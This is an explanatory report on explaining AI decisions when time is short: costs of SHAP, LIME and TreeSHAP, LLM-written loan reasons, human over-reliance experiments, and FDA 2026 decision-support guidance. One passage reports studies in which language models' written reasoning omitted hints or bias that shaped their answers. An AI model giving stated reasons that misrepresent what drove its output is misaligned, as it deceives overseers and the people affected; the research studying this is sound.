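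Psychoula and colleagues timed LIME and SHAP on the same card-fraud data, using 24 features. LIME took 4.4 to 5.2 seconds per explanation for every model tested. SHAP with 600 background rows took about 4 seconds for a single decision tree, but 23 for a random forest and 120 for gradient-boosted trees, both of which combine many trees. With 4,000 rows, SHAP took 242 seconds for the gradient-boosted trees, nearly all of an underwriter's 270 seconds. But LIME's explanations often differed considerably from the model's actual predictions on this data, which contained many categories, such as card type and email domain.

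They propose using LIME for real-time fraud prevention and SHAP for compliance and retrospective checks. This suits the time available at each stage, but the analyst and the customer may receive different reasons for the same decision, which could become a problem in a dispute. LIME takes 4 to 5 seconds, so it cannot explain a card payment within 50 milliseconds and could serve only an analyst who looks at a payment after the system has blocked or flagged it.

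### Exact values for decision trees

Sampling is unnecessary for many of the models that lenders use. Models that combine hundreds of decision trees are popular for tabular data such as loan applications. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm, generally known as TreeSHAP, that computes exact Shapley values for these models without going through every subset.

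TreeSHAP uses the fact that each path from the top of a tree to a final prediction, called a leaf, depends on only a few features. The algorithm follows every path and tracks what proportion of all feature subsets, grouped by size, would lead down it. It then adds up the contributions of all the leaves. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reports that the running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. The time no longer grows exponentially with the number of features in the whole model.

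Mohammadi and colleagues found that TreeSHAP took between 0.009 and 254 milliseconds per case on synthetic data, for models with 10 to 100,000 leaves. Even at the slowest speed, the lender could explain a day's 400 applications in under two minutes. Explanations for the smaller models would also meet the 50-millisecond limit for card payments.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so the same model and application always give the same attribution. But the attribution is exact only for a particular definition of an unknown feature. By default, TreeSHAP doesn't use background rows. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Lundberg and colleagues also offer a version that treats features as independent. Both versions are exact, but they can give different numbers for the same applicant.

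The arithmetic can also fail on very deep trees. Mohammadi and colleagues found that on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP's attributions summed to a total that was wrong by as much as a billion. The algorithm worked properly on a model limited to 20 levels. Mitchell and colleagues write that high-performance models built by boosting, a common way of combining trees, almost never go deeper than 16 levels. A lender is therefore unlikely to meet this problem, but its software can still check that the attributions add up to the score and withhold any explanation that fails.

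Mohammadi and colleagues' method, QuadraSHAP, avoided the failure and ran faster than TreeSHAP in every configuration they tested. It also lets the user set the largest acceptable error in advance. For a medical model with 396,065 features, an exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation, and allowing an error of up to one millionth cut this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers approximation error but not the computer's rounding error. The method works for trees and for other models whose calculation splits into products of one term per feature, which excludes most neural networks.

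Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, speed up TreeSHAP only for large batches of cases. In a test by Mitchell and colleagues, 40 ordinary processor cores were faster than a GPU for fewer than about 180 cases, because starting work on the GPU takes time. With 10,000 cases, the GPU was 13 to 19 times faster on medium and large models. A GPU would therefore help a lender explaining its whole loan book for an audit, but not a bank explaining one payment.

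### Training a second model to predict the attribution

Neural networks lack the tree structure that TreeSHAP uses. FastSHAP, developed by Jethani and colleagues, trains a second model to predict a case's Shapley values in one step. Training doesn't require a set of correct attributions because it uses the regression behind KernelSHAP as its objective. The second model learns from many cases what KernelSHAP would compute separately for each one.

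FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, or about 2.4 milliseconds each. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images from one set and 1,090 minutes for 1,000 from another. However, FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training for the first set and 146 for the second. Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 1,530 images from the first set and 135 from the second.

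*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains the second model on attributions that take little compute but are inaccurate, and relies on their errors averaging out. With the same total compute, its error was similar to FastSHAP's, so the lender can use whichever is more convenient.

With either method, the lender gives up a separate calculation for each applicant. The second model has learned from typical cases and could be wrong about an unusual one, such as an applicant with high debt and a very high income. Jethani and colleagues prove that the ideal second model would output exact Shapley values, but a real one has limited data and capacity. On tabular data, they also correct its output by spreading any shortfall equally across the features, so that the attributions add up to the score. They show that this brings the estimates closer to the true values. But since the correction guarantees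 the total, the lender can no longer use a correct total as evidence that the individual shares are right.

The lender also has to retrain the explainer each time it retrains its scoring model. Otherwise, underwriters would receive quick, plausible reasons based on a model no longer in use.

### Computing while cases wait

If applications wait in a queue overnight, the lender can use slow explanation methods. At 20 seconds each, explanations for 400 applications take 2.2 hours on one processor. Exact calculation for 20 features would take 116 hours on one processor, but ten processors could finish it in about twelve. The lender therefore has little reason to accept a less accurate explanation just because it is faster.

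An explanation computed in advance can go out of date before anyone reads it. If the applicant sends a corrected payslip in the morning, her score may change while last night's explanation stays on the screen. The software has to recompute the explanation whenever the data or the model changes, and block the old one until the new one is ready.

A bank can prepare some of the inputs for an explanation before a card payment happens, but it can't compute the explanation itself until then. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* describes calculating a card's past spending patterns in batches, for example once a month, and storing them. When a payment arrives, the system only has to look them up. The bank could use the time saved to compute an explanation, but patterns calculated last month won't show that somebody stole the card yesterday.

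### Models that need no separate explanation

With an interpretable model, the explanation takes almost no extra time. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each €1,000 of debt adds 2 points of risk and the average applicant owes €6,500. A debt of €14,000 then has a Shapley value of 15 points. For a single decision tree, the software can display the branch that the case followed.

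How much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model depends on the model and the data. On the card-fraud data, Psychoula and colleagues measured each model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fraud cases caught. Gradient-boosted trees scored 0.789, a single decision tree 0.752 and logistic regression, a linear method, 0.553. Replacing the boosted trees with the single tree would have lowered the score only slightly, provided that the tree was small enough to read, while switching to logistic regression would have lowered it substantially.

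A simple model can also misrepresent the world even when its explanation accurately describes how it works. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to assign weight to features that had no influence on the outcome. An underwriter reading those weights would learn exactly how the model reached its score but would be misled about what makes people risky.

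### Reasons written by a language model

A bare feature attribution is awkward to read, so a lender could have a large language model turn it into sentences. Language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time, so the delay grows with the length of the text. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token explanation takes 4 seconds, and 2,000 tokens of preliminary reasoning would add another 40. Those delays are acceptable when explanations are written overnight, but the same model would produce only two or three tokens in the 50 milliseconds available for a card payment.

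A language model that only rewrites an attribution plays no part in the score, but it may still get a figure wrong or add a plausible reason, such as that the applicant "has struggled to manage her finances". Software can check the figures in the text against the original list, but an invented reason is harder to catch automatically. The underwriter can't judge accuracy by how well the text reads, so it would be safer to show her the original list next to it.

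If the language model itself recommended refusal, there may be no attribution to compare its stated reasons with. Those reasons are more text generated by the same model, and they may not reflect what influenced the recommendation. A second request may also produce different reasons, so it is important to store the ones the underwriter saw.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be different for current models.

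*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the lender's situation. The researchers changed individual facts in a question, such as a person's identity or a medical symptom, and measured how much each change affected the model's answer. They compared these effects with the reasons the model gave. In some cases the explanations left out the influence of social bias, and in others they misstated which medical evidence had mattered. A loan explanation that cites debt when the applicant's postcode made the difference would fail in the same way.

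METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with clues too complicated to use without working through them step by step. It found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' written reasoning then nearly always revealed their use of the clue. This suggests that written reasons are more trustworthy when the model needs the writing to reach its answer. A model probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning to recommend refusing a short application, since it could reach the recommendation at once and write the reasons afterwards.

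The lender can test stated reasons as Matton and colleagues did, by changing the input. If the explanation gives debt as the deciding factor, the software can lower the debt, run the model again and check whether the recommendation changes. Because a language model's answers can vary on the same input, the software should run both versions several times. Ten runs of 4 seconds each would take 40 seconds, which is too long for an underwriter who has already opened the file, but the software can easily do them while the application is waiting.

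## How reviewers use explanations when time is limited

Even if an explanation is ready when the underwriter opens the file, she still has to use it well within her 4.5 minutes. An explanation helps validation if reviewers accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones in the time they have. Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on the second half of this test. Suppose an underwriter reviews 100 applications a day and the model is right about 90 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 86 of the right recommendations and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, so she makes 91 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 89 of the right ones and rejects 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 92. The explanations improve her accuracy by making her agree more often with a model that is usually right, but they make her worse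 at her job if the lender employs her to catch the model's errors.

The lender can't find this out by asking underwriters whether they like the explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it.

### What time pressure changes

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy, speed and over-reliance together in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 online participants acted as doctors to sick aliens and used on-screen rules to choose one medicine for each patient. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior but effective one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 per cent. Each recommendation came with an explanation, a symptom that linked the patient's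 condition to the medicine.

All participants worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per patient. The numbers turned red at zero, but participants did not have to stop. Some participants saw the recommendation with the question, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

| | Accuracy, no timers | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
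|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI shown with the question | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| AI shown after the participant's own answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The accuracy score gives half marks for an inferior medicine that works, but following a recommendation for one counts as over-reliance. When participants saw the AI's answer with the question, timers nearly halved the time per patient and hardly changed accuracy. But participants followed 59 per cent of the inferior or wrong recommendations, up from 41 per cent without timers, and a manager who tracked only time and accuracy would have missed that increase.

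In an earlier experiment with 159 participants, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. Over-reliance did not rise significantly under the timers. Participants who had worked with timers kept about the same pace once the timers were off. If the same happens in workplaces, a lender that gives hurried underwriters more time may not get more careful reviews straight away.

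Neither experiment shows what the explanations contributed, because no participant saw a recommendation without one. The participants were also laypeople solving unfamiliar puzzles, with all the information in front of them. An underwriter, by contrast, has years of experience and works from a loan file that may leave out something important.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of time by showing predictions without explanations. The 47 online participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, using ten facts about the student and the prediction of a model they were told was 85 per cent accurate. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct model prediction of medium difficulty.

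Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25 seconds. Their disagreement with the other predictions, most of which were correct, stayed near 10 per cent at every time limit. The extra 15 seconds therefore helped them reject errors without making them more suspicious in general, which is what an explanation should do. Even with 25 seconds, they accepted a third of the reversed predictions.

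More time can increase reliance on the system. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied spatial reasoning and counting tasks in which people gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. Participants were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of changing the time for the initial answer varied by task.

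These results may be compatible. People in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they had first, which was the model's prediction in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment and the participant's own in Cao and colleagues'. If a lender asks underwriters for their own view first, those without time to reconsider might then make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct recommendation.

Evidence from medicine weakly supports the findings of the experiments in which the AI's answer came first. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 study of computational pathology, covers 560 assessments made with AI help. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The participants' confidence barely changed, so they may not have noticed the difference. These averages combine reliance on good and bad advice.

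### Fraud analysts

Two linked experiments tested feature attributions with professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions. Neither imposed a time limit, but both measured how long each decision took. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed online purchases for which a retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and the six features that contributed most to the score. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

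Adding the model's score cut the analysts' average decision time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 per cent. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so 51 per cent is about as accurate as random guessing. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the analysts were still more accurate without the model.

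In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of about 15 per cent, increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

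The researchers judged the decisions by the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through errors, counting a missed fraud as costlier than a blocked sale. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
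|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
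| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score saved 28 seconds per case without making decisions worse. Much of the saving probably came from fewer escalations, since the researchers added ten minutes for each one and the escalation rate fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent. Genuine explanations then slowed the analysts by 6 to 16 seconds per case, with no measurable improvement. Revenue losses were about the same with fake explanations as with genuine ones.

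The share of frauds caught was about ten percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds (15 per cent of 500 transactions), too few to rule out real harm. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, because every analyst saw the data-only cases first and the cases with explanations last.

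The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of their decision in 24 per cent of cases with the score alone and in 36 per cent with LIME, the method with the highest revenue loss. In interviews, they said explanations had helped them decide where to look. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. That might save time, but it would also make it easier to miss evidence the model had not used.

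### Reviewers with a wrong or biased model

In many experiments the AI alone is more accurate than the people it assists, so anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. On three datasets, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

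An experiment with clinicians shows that explanations may help little when the model is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to the medical newspaper The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. Each reviewed nine cases and diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

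Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This should worry lenders, because underwriters' reviews are supposed to protect applicants from biased models. If clinicians could not use explanations to recognise biased predictions, an underwriter may not recognise that the lender's model is unfair to self-employed applicants.

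The clinicians worked through written cases in a survey, with no patient present. A doctor at the bedside could ask another question or order a test, which might expose the error, but would also have less time to read the explanation.

### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that explanations made no detectable difference on average. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations.

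People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as underwriting does, the second comparison gave −0.27. Showing an explanation did not significantly change either comparison. The researchers suggested that the field should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

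Whether the person or the AI performed better alone was a much better predictor of whether combining them helped. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The same kind of AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with only 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the system. If so, an experienced underwriter will get more out of reviewing recommendations than a new recruit, with or without an explanation.

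*AutoAnalysis*, a more recent analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes large language models. As in their earlier analysis, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation.

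One possible reason is that a language model's explanation can include facts and arguments the reader hadn't considered, whereas a feature attribution usually ranks data already on the screen. But the finding is an association across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the researchers call it exploratory and say it does not establish a cause. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so the explanations may have made people agree more often with an AI that was usually right, as in the underwriter's 92 correct decisions.

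The AI agents that selected the papers and extracted the numbers could also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result justifies new experiments on written explanations, but it isn't yet reliable enough for a lender to depend on such explanations to catch more errors.

Newer evidence from professionals is closer to the 2024 result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone and 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5 per cent, but the additional 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant.

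### Cheaper checking or more agreement

Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people over-rely on AI partly because they weigh the effort of checking its answer against the benefit of getting it right. When the researchers made a task harder, people who saw explanations used them more and relied less on wrong answers than people who saw only predictions. Over-reliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they paid a bonus for correct answers.

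*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation. A route through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can trace it. A prediction that a borrower will default is harder to verify because the outcome is in the future, and if the lender refuses the loan, it will never learn whether the prediction was right.

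Some parts of a loan explanation are easier to verify than others. Suppose the screen shows that a debt of €14,000 added 15 points to the applicant's risk. The underwriter can compare the debt with a bank statement in perhaps 20 seconds and may find that somebody typed an extra zero. She has no comparable way to check the 15 points or the total risk of 31 per cent. The explanation helps her find a wrong input quickly but hardly helps her find a wrong prediction based on correct inputs.

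The competing account is that explanations mainly make people agree with the system. Bansal and colleagues' result fits this account best, because explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. An explanation can make a recommendation look well founded without giving the reader a way to test it. The fraud analysts' extra confidence, which did not improve their decisions, seems to be a similar effect.

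An experiment can distinguish between the two accounts. If explanations make outputs easier to check, reviewers should accept fewer wrong outputs and at least as many correct ones. If explanations merely persuade, reviewers should accept more of both. Vasconcelos and colleagues observed less over-reliance in tasks where checking was worth the effort, which suggests that persuasion is not inevitable. When reviewers can't easily check an explanation, it may well still persuade them.

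Time pressure makes this worse for the underwriter because each check takes up a larger share of the review. A 20-second look at a bank statement takes about 7% of a 4.5-minute review, but it would take a third of a one-minute review.

Neither account resolves the further difficulty that checking the stated reasons doesn't reveal missing ones. Swaroop and colleagues' participants could easily verify their explanations against the rules on the screen, yet over-reliance reached 59 per cent when they were timed. Some of the recommended medicines worked but were inferior to another option. A participant who checked the explanation for one of these would have found nothing wrong and might have stopped looking. Similarly, an underwriter could confirm the debt figure and overlook a guarantor who wasn't included in the model's assessment.

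### Asking for the reviewer's own view first

One way to reduce over-reliance on a recommendation is to hide it until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations alone. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more than others, so these features may help least with the reviewers who are most likely to skim.

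In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's reduced over-reliance under the timers from 59 to 44 per cent and added 14 seconds per patient. Accuracy rose from 74 to 76 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Without timers, over-reliance was much the same whichever answer came first, so the remedy helped mainly when people were in a hurry, which is also when the extra seconds were hardest to spare.

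Professionals may react differently from puzzle solvers. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment on reading X-rays in which some participants saw the AI's findings immediately and others saw them only after making an initial diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that both groups took about the same time. They also cite the study for the concern that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. That would reduce over-reliance, but experts would also ignore some correct advice.

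When time is very short, starting without AI can also lower the quality of the work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi and colleagues (2026) studied people writing an argumentative essay from a set of documents. The task took about 20 minutes in pilot tests, according to Claire Fu, who described the work for the University of Chicago. The researchers gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30, and varied when participants could use a language model.

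With 10 minutes, participants who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better. Unlike someone validating a recommendation, an essay writer has no ready-made answer to accept or reject. Still, the result suggests that it is worth asking a reviewer for her own view only if she has enough time to form one.

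If this remedy added 14 seconds per application, as it did with the puzzles, it would take the lender about 93 extra minutes over 400 applications. Reading a loan file and writing down a provisional decision would take longer. If that added 90 seconds per application, it would use 600 of the team's 1,800 minutes a day and leave three minutes per application for the rest of the review. To keep the full 4.5 minutes for the rest of the review, the lender would need 2,400 minutes a day, or 5.3 underwriters instead of four.

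The value of this remedy depends on how many errors it prevents. Suppose the model gets 40 of the 400 recommendations wrong, and the remedy reduces over-reliance by 15 percentage points, as it did in the puzzles. The underwriters would catch six more errors a day, but would spend an extra 100 minutes for each one. That could be worthwhile for a large business loan but excessive for a €500 overdraft. The 15-point reduction was measured in laypeople treating fictional aliens, so the lender would have to measure the effect on its own underwriters.

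### Saving the effort for doubtful cases

The lender could save reviewers' time by asking for an independent view only when the score is close to the 25 per cent limit. If 80 applications a day fall into that range, spending 90 extra seconds on each takes 120 minutes, leaving an average of 4.2 minutes per application for the rest of the work. If half of the model's 40 errors are among these 80, the same 15-point improvement would catch three more errors, or one for every 40 minutes of added review time.

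Rastogi and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 479 participants, again using the student predictions. One group had 25 seconds per case when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same time limits and also saw whether the model's confidence was high or low. Other groups had about the same total time, split evenly or at random across cases, or worked without the model.

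Giving participants more time on doubtful cases made little difference on its own. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, they were right 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent when every case got equal time. Participants who also saw the confidence label were right 43.8 per cent of the time. The label may account for most of that improvement, but the experiment didn't test the label without the change in time limits. The label is a very short explanation that an underwriter could read in a second.

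Even 43.8 per cent accuracy was well below the 61.8 per cent people achieved on the same cases without a prediction. The wrong prediction misled those who saw it, and neither the extra time nor the label fully offset this effect. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, with or without the model.

A policy based on the model's confidence will also miss its confident errors. In this experiment, people working alone were right in only 29.8 per cent of the cases where the model was confident and wrong, so extra time might not have helped much. At the lender, though, an applicant with a mistyped debt of €140,000 could get a score far above the limit and so fall outside the doubtful range, even though an underwriter with the bank statement would easily find the error. The lender could catch some of these errors by also sending a random sample of confident recommendations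 for the slower review.

Reserving explanations themselves for doubtful cases is less promising on the evidence so far. Explanations did not improve the fraud analysts' decisions, even though most of the cases they saw were doubtful. The retailer's system had already approved 82 per cent of transactions and rejected 3 per cent automatically. People may also give more weight to help that appears only occasionally. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment without timers, people relied on wrong advice more when they got recommendations in only some cases. This effect disappeared under time pressure, when over-reliance was already high.

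The lender could instead adapt the screen to the underwriter. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied on recommendations in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard questions under time pressure, these people were right 70 per cent of the time when asked for their own answer first, and 55 per cent when they saw the recommendation at once. Other participants did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation at once. The analysis was exploratory. A lender that adapted its screens this way would also have to tell some underwriters why theirs were slower than their colleagues'.

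### Explaining before or after the recommendation

A screen can also show the reasons before the recommendation, after it, or both. Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) compared these arrangements in *When to Explain?* with 303 participants, using a biased and an unbiased AI system. Explaining beforehand seemed most valuable when the system was biased, while explaining afterwards was more favourable when it was not. Participants who got both explanations felt better able to judge how far to trust the system, although the researchers noted concerns about repetition.

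The lender can't easily act on this because it would need to know whether its model was biased before choosing the order. The experiment also measured how people perceived the system and how much they trusted it, not whether they rejected more of its wrong outputs. Showing the explanation twice also adds reading time. If it adds 25 seconds per application, the team loses 167 minutes a day, and the only benefit may be that reviewers feel better informed.

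The lender could compare the arrangements itself by giving its underwriters past applications, some with correct recommendations and some with known errors, under the usual 4.5-minute limit. It would randomly vary whether an explanation appears and where, then count the correct recommendations they accept and the wrong ones they reject. Because the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, the errors in refusals would have to be ones it can establish from the file, such as a wrong debt figure. Underwriters who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual. Mixing the test cases into the ordinary queue would avoid this, provided the underwriters have agreed to it and nobody acts on the results.

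## Decisions too fast for a human to validate

Underwriters with 4.5 minutes per application can at least compare a debt with a bank statement. A doctor who gets an alarm about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have to start treatment before she can find out what triggered the alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether there is time for such checks when deciding which medical software to regulate.

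Its current policy is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. Software that advises health professionals escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
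2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for and which data it needs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and pointing out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. But no explanation is enough if the software is for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

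It cites a single 2004 conference paper for that last claim. Later experiments give the claim some support. For example, Swaroop and colleagues found that people solving puzzles over-relied more when they worked against a timer. But the main argument doesn't depend on psychology. A doctor who needs five minutes to read the basis for a recommendation and has two minutes to act can't review it, however sceptical she is.

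Software can also fail the fourth criterion when the doctor has plenty of time. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, but the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, given enough detail about the test data or identified the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

### The same advice with less time

The guidance contains several pairs of similar programs that the FDA treats differently because of the time available:

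| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon | Recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency, where the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
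| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The programs on the left each give a single recommendation or estimate, which technically fails the third criterion. The FDA overlooks this if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

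When software makes a recommendation for a patient with chronic back pain, the patient can go home while the doctor compares it with the patient's history and perhaps asks a colleague. A doctor treating someone after a car crash may have to decide at once. Even if the software showed both doctors the same explanation, only the first would have time to test the recommendation against it.

The FDA has not specified how much time a professional needs to review a recommendation, although the cardiovascular pair might suggest a cut-off at 24 hours. At the agency's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that software does not fail the fourth criterion simply because it predicts harm within 24 hours or because the patient is in acute care. The professional must have enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation.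 The law firm Covington points out that the 2022 guidance had already raised the question of when a decision is "time critical", and that the 2026 version still does not answer it.

The forecast period differs from the time available for review, which is a good reason not to use it as the test. A warning about the next 24 hours may leave an hour to read the file if treatment can wait, and no time if it can't. But without a threshold, developers have to guess whether their program counts as time-critical. One program in the guidance uses daily measurements, such as heart rate, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to be hospitalized. The FDA calls this time-critical without specifying how far ahead the program predicts.

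A developer could time clinicians as they review the basis for a recommendation and compare that time with how soon treatment has to begin. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability tests, but Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations about which tests would be enough.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and the fourth criteria. The FDA reasoned that such software directs the professional to take a specific action and substitutes for her judgment. In 2026, the FDA dropped urgency from the third criterion but kept it in the fourth. The first 2026 version, dated 6 January, still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA deleted that mention in the 29 January version.

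Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software remains the same. That is true of urgent programs, but the change in how the FDA treats single recommendations makes time more important for the others. Under the 2022 guidance, any risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, so a cardiovascular risk score was a device whether it predicted risk over ten years or ten hours. Now the long-range version can avoid enforcement, while the short-range version is regulated because of the doctor's lack of time.

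### Testing in place of individual review

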